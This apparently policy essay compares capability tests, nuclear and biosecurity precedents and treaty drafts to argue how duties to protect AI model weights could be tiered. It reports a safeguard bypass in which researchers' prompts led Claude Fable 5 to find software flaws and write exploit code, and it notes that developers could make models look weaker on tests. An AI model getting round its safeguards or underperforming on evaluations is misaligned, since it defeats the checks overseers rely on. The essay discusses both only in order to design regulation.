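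A test result also goes out of date when the developer improves the model. A clearance for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, would have been little use in judging GLM-5.3, whose gains came from later training. Google reassesses checkpoints after each round of later training. A security duty needs a similar rule, and test results also need an expiry date because better tools could make an unchanged model more useful to a thief.

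These problems all make a model look safer than it is, but tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios don't measure the error in any single test, because they compare tidy test problems with messy research work. But they suggest that a regulator could overestimate how much a high-scoring model would help someone with a long, practical project such as making a weapon.

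METR's November results support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This difficulty matters most for Anthropic's and Google's thresholds on automated AI research, where the recommended security level is SL4, because choosing a research direction takes judgment that no automatic check can grade.

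### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 Anthropic said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the end. A duty that depended on the best evidence would therefore take effect only after the model was out of date.

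Anthropic responded by adding the safeguards without waiting for certainty. According to Bengio and colleagues, several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A law could adopt the same burden of proof by requiring safeguards unless a developer shows that its model is safe. This would shorten the delay, but it would also burden small developers with the cost of proving that harmless models are harmless, unless the proof were cheap.

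Even the wording of a threshold can be uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify that its threshold of a doubled pace of progress referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A legislature usually can't make such corrections in weeks, as a company can, so a statute would do better to define the harm and let a technical agency define the tests.

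Outside evaluators with good access have not removed the uncertainty. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the research threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing material. A regulator would need to see all the evidence, because a competitor or a court could not check a finding based on the public version alone.

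### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 a disputed judgment about a model's abilities had immediate legal force. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. His letter required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

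In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later traced this to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

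The two sides disagreed about what that report showed. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same problems and found that many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said no review by other agencies was required and that CAISI, the government's testing centre, handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

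Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the government had found a real danger that Anthropic then fixed, or had overreacted and changed its mind.

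Part of the difficulty was that the industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

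The order concerned access to the models, and nobody had stolen any weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting a foreign user send prompts is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules, but that giving someone the weights probably is.

Disputes over what a safeguard blocks need not delay a duty to protect the weights. The argument was over Fable 5's safeguards, which a thief with the weights could remove. A weight security duty would depend on the underlying model, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Both models' weights would therefore have deserved the same strong protection whichever side was right about the bypass.

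Mistakes would also do less damage, because a developer can keep selling access while it guards its weights. The order, by contrast, took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for more than two weeks. A regulator can therefore justify requiring provisional protection on weaker evidence than it would need to switch a model off. The developer should still get written reasons and a prompt appeal. Anthropic had the staff to rerun the tests, retrain a filter and negotiate with the government within 18 days, but Birch would struggle to do any of these.

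The administration's June executive order sets up a more regular process for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. This access may help officials judge whether a release is safe, but, like the MONITOR Act's approval process, it would come too late to protect the weights.

### Who would test small developers

Existing evaluators concentrate on the best-known models and cannot test all of those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model long after its release or not at all. Anthropic has said that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broad external reviews of its risk reports, and GovAI replies that the company could do more to help create them. If the largest developers have trouble finding reviewers, hundreds of small ones could not all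 expect a full evaluation.

Good tests are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to establish its difficulty would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, before counting the work of designing the tasks. But many developers can use the same test. If a government paid $1 million to create one and 200 small developers used it, the cost would be $5,000 per developer.

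Small developers may not need the newest tests. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and are now too easy to separate the leading models. Such tests can still show that a model is much weaker than the leading ones. Anthropic's quick biology tests are no longer informative for its own models because those models pass them. Dogwood's spelling tutor would fail them, which would be good evidence that it is harmless.

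A screening test is easier than a full evaluation because it only has to show that a model is clearly less capable than a reference model that regulators already consider safe. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A ranking is often enough for screening, but not for setting the gap below an alert threshold, which requires knowing how far away the danger is.

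The large developers already assess capability in two steps. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists a preliminary assessment before a comprehensive one, much like Google's checks on new versions of its models. A regulator's version of this process would need some protection against gaming. The regulator could keep the questions secret and put them to the model through the developer's interface, so that the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. It should also require a version of the model without refusal training, because otherwise a knowledgeable model could fail a biology test by refusing to answer.

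Some invented figures show what a screen could save. Suppose small developers have 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a full evaluation costs $200,000. Fully evaluating every model would cost $200 million. A $5,000 screen that catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would clear 883 models, including one dangerous one. The regulator would then fully evaluate the other 117, for a total cost of $28.4 million.

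Whether that miss is acceptable depends on the harm. In the earlier example, securing a dangerous model was worth a net $80 million a year, so one miss raises the cost of screening to $108.4 million, still well below $200 million. If the screen caught only 80% of the dangerous models, it would miss four, and the total would be about $348 million. Even if the full evaluation never made a mistake, the cheap screen would be worth using as long as it caught roughly nine in ten dangerous models. A regulator should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid missing dangerous models.

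### An easy number and a contested finding

Accountants can verify a developer's revenue from its records, and they will usually agree on the figure. A finding about a model's capability is harder to make and easier to dispute, but better evidence about the model can overturn it. The same evidence would not overturn an exemption based on the developer's revenue.

The same invented values can be used to compare the costs of the revenue rule and the capability test. The example assumes 100 small firms with one model each, all exempt under the revenue rule. As before, the capability test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and a three-month appeal cuts the cost of a false alarm from $20 million to $5 million. The table leaves out the cost of testing.

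| Dangerous models among 100 | Revenue exemption | Capability test without appeal | Capability test with a three-month appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $160 million | $228 million | $81 million |
| 5 | $400 million | $270 million | $128 million |

When dangerous models are rare and wrong findings stand all year, the revenue exemption costs less than the capability test, even though it misses every dangerous model. If developers can appeal quickly, the capability test costs less. The case for a capability test therefore depends as much on how fast the regulator can correct a mistake as on how accurate the test is.

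The comparison may overstate how well capability tests would work in practice, since firms that expect expensive duties have reason to make their models look weak. It also assumes that a secure host can take a flagged model immediately. Without one, Birch's weights would remain exposed until the defences were built, even if the test correctly flagged its model.

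## What nuclear and other graduated rules show

Regulators in other fields have spent decades matching duties to hazard and deciding how much to excuse those who hold the least hazardous material. The most instructive case is nuclear inspection, where for more than thirty years inspectors offered lighter duties to countries with little nuclear material. Those duties left out the checks needed to confirm that a country qualified for them.

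### The allowance for small quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses into bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each of these countries to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model document, INFCIRC/153. Part I of the agreement contains the basic promises, and Part II sets out the procedures for reports and inspections.

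Part II suits a country with reactors and fuel plants, but most members of the treaty have neither. Their nuclear material is often depleted uranium, which hospitals use to shield radiation sources. According to the IAEA's *Overview of Safeguards Requirements for States with Limited Nuclear Material and Activities* (2011), the agency began offering these countries a Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) in 1971 and standardised its text in 1974. The protocol suspends most of Part II while a country's holdings stay within certain limits.

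To qualify under the 1974 text, a country could not have nuclear material in a "facility", such as a reactor, a fuel plant or a separate store. Its total holdings also had to stay within the limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) reproduces. Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of 1 kilogram, but weaker material counts for less. A country adds up:

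- the full weight of any plutonium
- *w* × *e* for uranium enriched to 20% or more
- *w* × 5*e*² for enriched uranium below 20%

Here *w* is the weight of the uranium and *e* is its enrichment, the fraction that can readily sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium have separate limits.

| Material | How much of each kilogram counts | Most a country could hold |
|---|---|---|
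| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.9 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.2 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 0.0125 kg | 80 kg |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% | Separate limit | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | Separate limit | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Separate limit | 20 tonnes |

The first four rows assume that the country holds nothing else from that group. A country with 400 grams of plutonium and 30 kilograms of 5% uranium would have a total of 0.775 kilograms (0.4 + 0.375) and still qualify. The IAEA's planning figure for the plutonium in one bomb is 8 kilograms, so the limit leaves a wide margin.

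The two uranium formulas give the same result at 20% enrichment, so a country gains almost nothing by keeping its uranium at 19.9%. By contrast, a weight security law that jumped from SL2 to SL4 at a test score of 80 would give developers a reason to aim for 79.

### An exemption that nobody could check

A country with a protocol still had to keep its promise not to divert material, maintain a national system for tracking what it held, and report imports and exports at least once a year. The 1974 text suspended most other requirements, as the guide's comparison of the two versions shows.

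| Duty | 1974 text | Revised text of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material | Suspended | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the text takes effect |
| Report on material used outside facilities | Suspended | Keep the information up to date |
| Tell the IAEA about a new facility | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the country decides to build |
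| Accept inspections | Suspended | Accept those that check the initial report, and special inspections |

According to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia's *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, the IAEA could not verify that a country qualified for a small quantities protocol because it received no initial report and could not send inspectors. In effect, it granted the protocol whenever it had no information that the country did not qualify.

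The exemption legally ended if a country acquired 3 kilograms of plutonium. Its protocol then stopped operating and the full procedures applied. But the IAEA would find out only if the country admitted having the plutonium or someone else noticed.

An honest government could also be wrong about its own holdings. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia write that many countries with protocols are developing countries that may have no nuclear laws or regulator. To prepare an initial report, officials have to find out what their companies and research institutes are doing. Birch may be in a similar position, since a company that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons cannot give a reliable assurance that the model is harmless.

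A law that excused small developers from screening tests because their models are probably harmless would repeat the mistake exactly. California's revenue threshold repeats it less directly. The state can check a developer's revenue, but it cannot check whether developers below the threshold hold dangerous models, and the exemption is safe only if they don't.

Nobody appears to have caught a country using the protocol to hide a weapons programme. That is only mildly reassuring, because the exemption removed the inspections most likely to detect such a programme.

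### The reform of 2005

The IAEA first described the problem in its annual safeguards report for 2003. In May 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, offered the Board of Governors two solutions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole*, he favoured abolishing the protocol. That would have required countries with only hospital shielding to file regular accounts and accept routine inspections, as countries with reactors do.

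On September 20, 2005, the Board decided to keep the protocol but change it. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists the changes. Countries with the protocol must send an initial report and give early notice of any plan to build a facility, and inspectors may visit them. A country with an existing or planned facility can no longer have the protocol.

The revised protocol is still light, because it suspends routine inspections and regular accounting reports. After the Board approved the draft, IAEA staff suspended two more requirements in response to comments from member states, though ElBaradei's report had proposed keeping them. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that these two requirements would have added nothing substantial and might have given the impression that the agency was imposing unintended obligations.

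This compromise has worked reasonably well where countries have adopted it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA reached a formal conclusion about nuclear material in 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The other 15 all had protocols that used the old text. An initial report and a right to inspect were therefore enough for the agency to reach some conclusion about every country with the revised text, without the burden of abolishing the protocols.

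For 31 countries without an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the IAEA could conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Under a light tier of rules, inspectors can confirm what a holder reports more easily than they can find what it has left out.

The nuclear reform supports giving small AI developers a short screening test and letting the regulator repeat it. The regulator would not need to audit Dogwood every year, but it would need the right to test Dogwood's spelling tutor if it had doubts.

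### Twenty years of holdouts

The Board could stop approving the old text, but it could not change protocols already in force without each country's consent. In December 2005 the agency wrote to every country with a protocol, asking it to accept the new terms. According to the IAEA, 76 states had protocols in force at the time of the decision and another 12 had signed them.

In April 2022, 96 states had working protocols, and 26 of those states still used the old text. That number fell to 15 in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 13 states on the old text and 86 on the revised one as of June 30, 2025. Some states still used the old text in June 2026, when the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged them to update or rescind their protocols.

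Lack of staff explains some of the delay. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the countries with working protocols had not named anyone for the IAEA to contact about safeguards. The agency's guide says that a country with a protocol might have only two people mainly responsible for the work, and they may have other jobs too. These governments also had little to gain from hurrying, since the old text required less of them.

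The number of countries on the old text fell by about 6% a year on average between the Board's decision and April 2022, then by about 20% a year over the next three years. During those three years, the IAEA went from warning that it was struggling to reach conclusions about these countries to announcing that it would no longer reach any. The refusal may have embarrassed some governments into acting, but the agency was also lobbying them and offering practical help, so it is hard to separate the causes.

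A legislature can repeal a bad exemption without each exempt firm's consent, so a national weight security law need not take twenty years to fix. An international agreement might take that long, unless it lets members tighten the exemption later without unanimous consent.

### Saudi Arabia outgrows its protocol

Saudi Arabia was on the IAEA's 2011 list of countries with protocols. In 2018 it began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. Under the 1974 text, an unfuelled reactor did not end the exemption, so the kingdom could finish the reactor with its protocol still in force, as long as it gave the IAEA six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material.

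The kingdom rescinded the protocol in 2024. Under the revised text, the exemption would have ended about six years earlier, when the government decided to build, giving inspectors those years to study the design and plan their checks.

The difference in timing matters for AI because a developer can build up to a dangerous model in the same way. A duty that begins when a test detects a dangerous ability resembles the 1974 text, since the model may be dangerous before it is protected. Under a rule like the 2005 one, Birch would have to notify the regulator when it decided to train a model likely to become dangerous, and have a secure host ready before the first checkpoint.

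Ending the exemption did not place Saudi Arabia under the strictest inspections. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that could allow it to enrich uranium up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). The association, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, notes that uranium at that level can quickly be enriched further for use in a bomb. The agreement does not require an Additional Protocol, which would bring stricter inspections, even though the crown prince has said the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

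Under the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal, inspectors already at a covered site could enter any part of it with two hours' notice, and otherwise they would have to give 24 hours, according to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They would have no such right at undeclared sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the terms very satisfactory for this agreement but acknowledged that an Additional Protocol provides more access. Reuters adds that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States to at least acquiesce. American lawmakers had not approved the deal when the story appeared on November 18.

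Inspecting at short notice makes it harder to hide something at a known site, but it doesn't help inspectors find sites they don't know about. Under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, developers keep a register of every place where they store a model's weights. An inspector who could visit only those places would not find a copy that an employee had made and stored somewhere unlisted.

### What a country holds, and how rich it is

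Wealth played no part in these exemptions. Saudi Arabia's exemption under its protocol ended because of the reactor, not because its wealth had changed. The 2011 list includes rich countries, such as Monaco, Qatar, Singapore and New Zealand, and poor ones, such as Chad and Haiti. Jamaica is much poorer than Singapore, but it has a small research reactor at a university and is not on the list.

The SQP is a precedent for grading duties by hazard, though the word "small" in its name can make it look like a precedent for exempting small firms. "Small" refers to the quantity of nuclear material, and the rule would treat a rich country with 2 kilograms of plutonium the same as a poor one. A similar rule for AI would excuse Cedar, the large firm with a harmless model, and put Birch under the full procedures.

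The IAEA grades countries above the limits by hazard too. Its analysts estimate how long each country would take to obtain material for a bomb by every plausible route, and sort the routes into those taking two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency most frequently and intensively checks short routes and those that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, so finer grading does not have to increase inspections.

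These estimates take a country's technical skill into account, because a country with skilled engineers could convert its material sooner. The holder's skill matters there because safeguards treat the holder as the possible wrongdoer. A weight security duty mainly guards against thieves, so the relevant skill is the thief's. A regulator could still borrow the idea of conversion time by asking how much further training a stolen model would need to become dangerous. Dogwood's spelling tutor would need a great deal, but a general model that lacks only data on pathogens might need just weeks.

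### Guarding the material itself

The SQP governs verification, meaning the reports and inspections that let the IAEA check on a government. Other rules govern how laboratories are guarded. In AI law, the corresponding duties are to report and to be audited, not to protect the weights.

Those other rules are closer to a weight security duty. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and the IAEA's security recommendations sort nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity. The main thresholds for fresh material are below. Uranium quantities count only the uranium-235.

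| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

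The convention sets protection levels for material stored during international transport. Category III material requires an area with controlled access. Category II requires a physical barrier, few entrances, and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices. Category I adds trustworthiness checks on everyone who enters, and guards in close contact with a response force. An amendment in force since 2016 extends the convention to material that countries use and store at home, but leaves governments more discretion over the details of protecting it.

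Both sets of rules apply to a university with 900 grams of plutonium. If its country has no other nuclear material, the country is below the 1-kilogram limit and may keep a Small Quantities Protocol, with no routine inspections. But the plutonium falls in Category II, so the university needs barriers and constant surveillance. The mixed position on weight security would treat Birch in much the same way, with light paperwork but strong protection.

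The weakest-link objection also explains why small holdings of nuclear material need guarding. A non-state group trying to obtain weapons technology has no reason to prefer plutonium from a large country. The IAEA warns in its 2011 booklet that a state without control of its nuclear material may become a target for such groups.

The categories make one allowance for how hard the material is to steal. Governments may place some used fuel one category lower while it is so radioactive that anyone who handled it without shielding would soon receive a dangerous dose. This allowance is sensible for most thieves, but much less so for one who is willing to die. Google's SL2+ recommendation for models that help novices make weapons depends on a similar judgment, that the people who most want the model are poorly equipped to steal it.

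### Microbes, toxins and the one-week rule

A thief can grow more of a stolen microbe, a complication that nuclear security doesn't have. American "select agent" rules cover several dozen microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. An organisation generally has to register with the government before holding one, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access.

The agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, are in a more strictly regulated group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, continue to monitor those staff, and place at least three security barriers around the agents. A small biotechnology company with anthrax must take the same measures as a large university.

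An institution's size is not much of a safeguard in this field. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at a large US Army laboratory. This is one reason the Tier 1 rules concentrate on insiders, whom fences and guards do little to stop.

The rules exempt small quantities of toxins. A lead researcher may keep up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1 gram of ricin without registering. Living microbes on the list have no such exemption, because a few cells can grow into a large culture. One copy of a model's weights can likewise be used to make any number of others, so a law has no reason to exempt a holder for having only one.

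The rules also cover people who did not expect to hold anything dangerous. If a hospital laboratory that never registered to keep anthrax finds it in a patient's sample, the laboratory must notify the government, secure the sample, and generally destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

Lawmakers could give Birch a similar choice. If a screening test unexpectedly found a dangerous ability, Birch could have a week to move the weights to a secure host or delete them, instead of a year to build its own SL3 facility. At the 30% yearly risk of theft assumed earlier for light protection, the chance of theft during that week would be about 0.7%.

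The hospital has an easier choice, however, because it has no commercial use for the anthrax and can treat the patient without keeping it. Birch may have spent its investors' money on the model and have nothing else to sell. The one-week rule would be reasonable only if a host were ready to take the weights. Registered laboratories make the rule workable for microbes, but AI has no established equivalent.

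### Two rules that take account of size

The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. But it covers some kinds of firm whatever their size, including providers of public communications networks and companies that run the internet's naming system. A national government can also apply the duties to a small firm if the firm is the only provider of an essential service, or if a disruption to its service could seriously affect public safety, security or health.

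This rule exempts small companies, with an exception for hazardous ones. Birch, with forty employees and little revenue, would normally be exempt, and the exception might not cover it. The exception mostly concerns what happens when a service stops, but a thief who copies Birch's weights leaves its service running. A version for AI would have to depend on how much harm a theft could do.

The exception also depends on officials knowing which small firms matter. A government can easily identify an island's only electricity supplier, because everyone there uses it. A small company with a dangerous model may have few customers and no obvious importance until somebody tests the model. An exception for hazard would therefore need a screening test to avoid the flaw in the 1974 protocol.

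NIS2 also allows for size in a second way, which is harder to defend for weights. The firms it covers must take measures proportionate to the risk, and their size is one factor in deciding what is proportionate. That is sensible for a small water company, whose failure would affect fewer people than a large company's would, but the theft of Birch's model could do as much harm as the theft of Alder's.

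Payment card rules distinguish more clearly between protecting data and proving that it is protected. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require shops of all sizes that handle card data to follow a common security standard, usually through contracts with the shops' banks. The proof required depends on how many card payments a shop takes each year. A shop with more than six million annual payments on one of the largest networks generally needs a detailed annual assessment, while a corner shop can usually fill in a questionnaire about its own security.

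A shop can avoid most of the work by sending customers to an approved payment company and never handling card numbers itself. Many small shops do this because it costs less than securing their own systems, and Birch's hosting option is similar. After a breach, the card networks may also require stronger proof of compliance from a shop of any size. A weight security law could similarly let Birch assess its own compliance until it had an incident or failed a spot check.

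Neither an outside assessment nor a large budget guarantees security. In 2013 thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, which had passed its assessment earlier that autumn. They got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Banks could cancel and replace the stolen cards, which is partly why the card networks can tolerate self-assessment by millions of shops. Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of Birch's model, so the regulator would need more spot checks than the card networks do.

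The rules would treat Birch very differently if lawmakers adapted them to model weights.

| Rule adapted | Birch's position |
|---|---|
| Small Quantities Protocol, 1974 text | Light duties if Birch believes its model is harmless, with no right for the regulator to test it |
| Small Quantities Protocol, revised text | Must report what the model can do, accept tests, and give notice before training a dangerous one |
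| Physical protection categories | Protection that matches the model's hazard |
| Select agent rules | Full protection, or a week to transfer or delete a model that unexpectedly proves dangerous |
| NIS2 | Exempt unless the government identifies it as critical |
| Payment card rules | Same protection as Alder, but with self-assessment |

A law could combine the second, third and last rows. Birch would then file a short report, meet a security level that depends on its model, and face no annual outside audit unless something went wrong.

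### A hazard that no scale can weigh

All of the nuclear rules depend on measurements that are much easier to make than a finding about an AI model. Two competent laboratories that analyse the same piece of uranium will get nearly the same weight and enrichment. Anthropic and METR studied much the same confidential evidence about Anthropic's models, and both remained uncertain whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. A formula like the one in paragraph 37 would give a precise answer for a model only if regulators first agreed on the inputs.

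Select agent rules are a little closer to the AI case, since they depend on expert judgment about which microbes to list. But a laboratory can identify a listed agent with a standard test. Regulators cannot list every dangerous model in advance, and a developer can produce a new one in weeks by fine-tuning an old one.

Nuclear hazards also change slowly. A kilogram of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1974, and the limits in paragraph 37 have lasted for half a century. An AI model's hazard can rise as prompts and tools improve, or the case for guarding it can disappear suddenly when another developer publishes a comparable model. Unlike the nuclear limits, the tiers in a weight security law would need regular review to decide whether to tighten or loosen them.

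A nuclear programme is also harder to hide than a trained AI model. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images, yet Grossi reported in November 2026 that the country had built an extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Satellite images may show the data centre where a company trains a very large model, but they cannot show a copy of the finished weights on a few disks in an office. Early notice of a decision to train a model is therefore more valuable than early notice of a reactor, but a requirement to give it is also harder to enforce against a developer who keeps quiet.

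The greatest difference between nuclear material and model weights is that weights can be copied. If someone steals 100 grams of plutonium from a store, an inspector with good records can discover the loss by weighing what remains. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. An inspector would have to examine records of who opened the files and how much data left the building. A holder in a light tier would therefore need to keep those records even if it seldom had to show them to anyone.

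## How an international agreement could set the tiers

Weights can cross a border in minutes, so one country's rules do little good if another country guards equally dangerous models poorly. An international agreement could set a common standard, but it would have to decide which countries owe the full duties and which qualify for a lighter tier, like the one for countries with little nuclear material.

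Government agreements on AI are still at an early stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These commitments don't address the theft of weights. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the two countries could cooperate on more cross-border risks if they had ways to check each other's compliance. The detailed treaty drafts have come from researchers and campaigners.

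### Where the drafts draw their lines

MIRI's draft agreement is the strictest of the recent ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of existing models would be capped at a lower level, 10^23 operations. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

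Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but say nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before training it. That is a good reason to use compute in a rule about future training, but a weaker one in a rule about guarding existing weights, because evaluators can test models that have already been trained.

None of the draft's fifteen articles requires anyone to protect existing weights from theft. An international technical body could demand copies of the models trained under its supervision, and would have to maintain strong security itself. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, adds that this body would coordinate security standards at monitored facilities, though those facilities exist mainly to control what the chips do. An appendix to the draft recommends better security for AI projects as preparation for a treaty, not as a duty under it.

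A ban on training would make this gap more serious. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. If nobody could legally train a replacement, a stolen copy might stay valuable for years.

The thief would not need a monitored facility to run the model either. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory. That is enough to run a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. In about a week, the same chips could train the model for another 10^22 operations without anyone's approval.

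Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They accept that an agreement would also have to control the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which suggests that using models may soon speed up the creation of superintelligence, or may already do so.

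*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) addresses security more directly, proposing a conditional AI safety treaty that would require developers of models above a compute threshold to undergo information security audits. Accredited private firms could carry out the audits. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and could add other measures to it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause its development.

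The security audits would apply only to developers. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computing they use, but a cloud company that held Alder's weights would not need an audit.

Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals, whose compute thresholds range from 10^21 operations, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, in one by PauseAI. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though the people proposing them are worried about much the same dangers. A proposal by Cass-Beggs and others comes closer to grading by hazard. It would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory, and prohibit those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures exist. It also includes information security requirements, but its risk levels are qualitative, so someone would still have to decide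 which level applies to a particular model.

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, would have governments prohibit the development, transfer and possession of dangerous AI systems. This wording could cover cloud hosts and licensees, which can possess models they never trained, but it would impose a ban rather than a duty to guard the weights.

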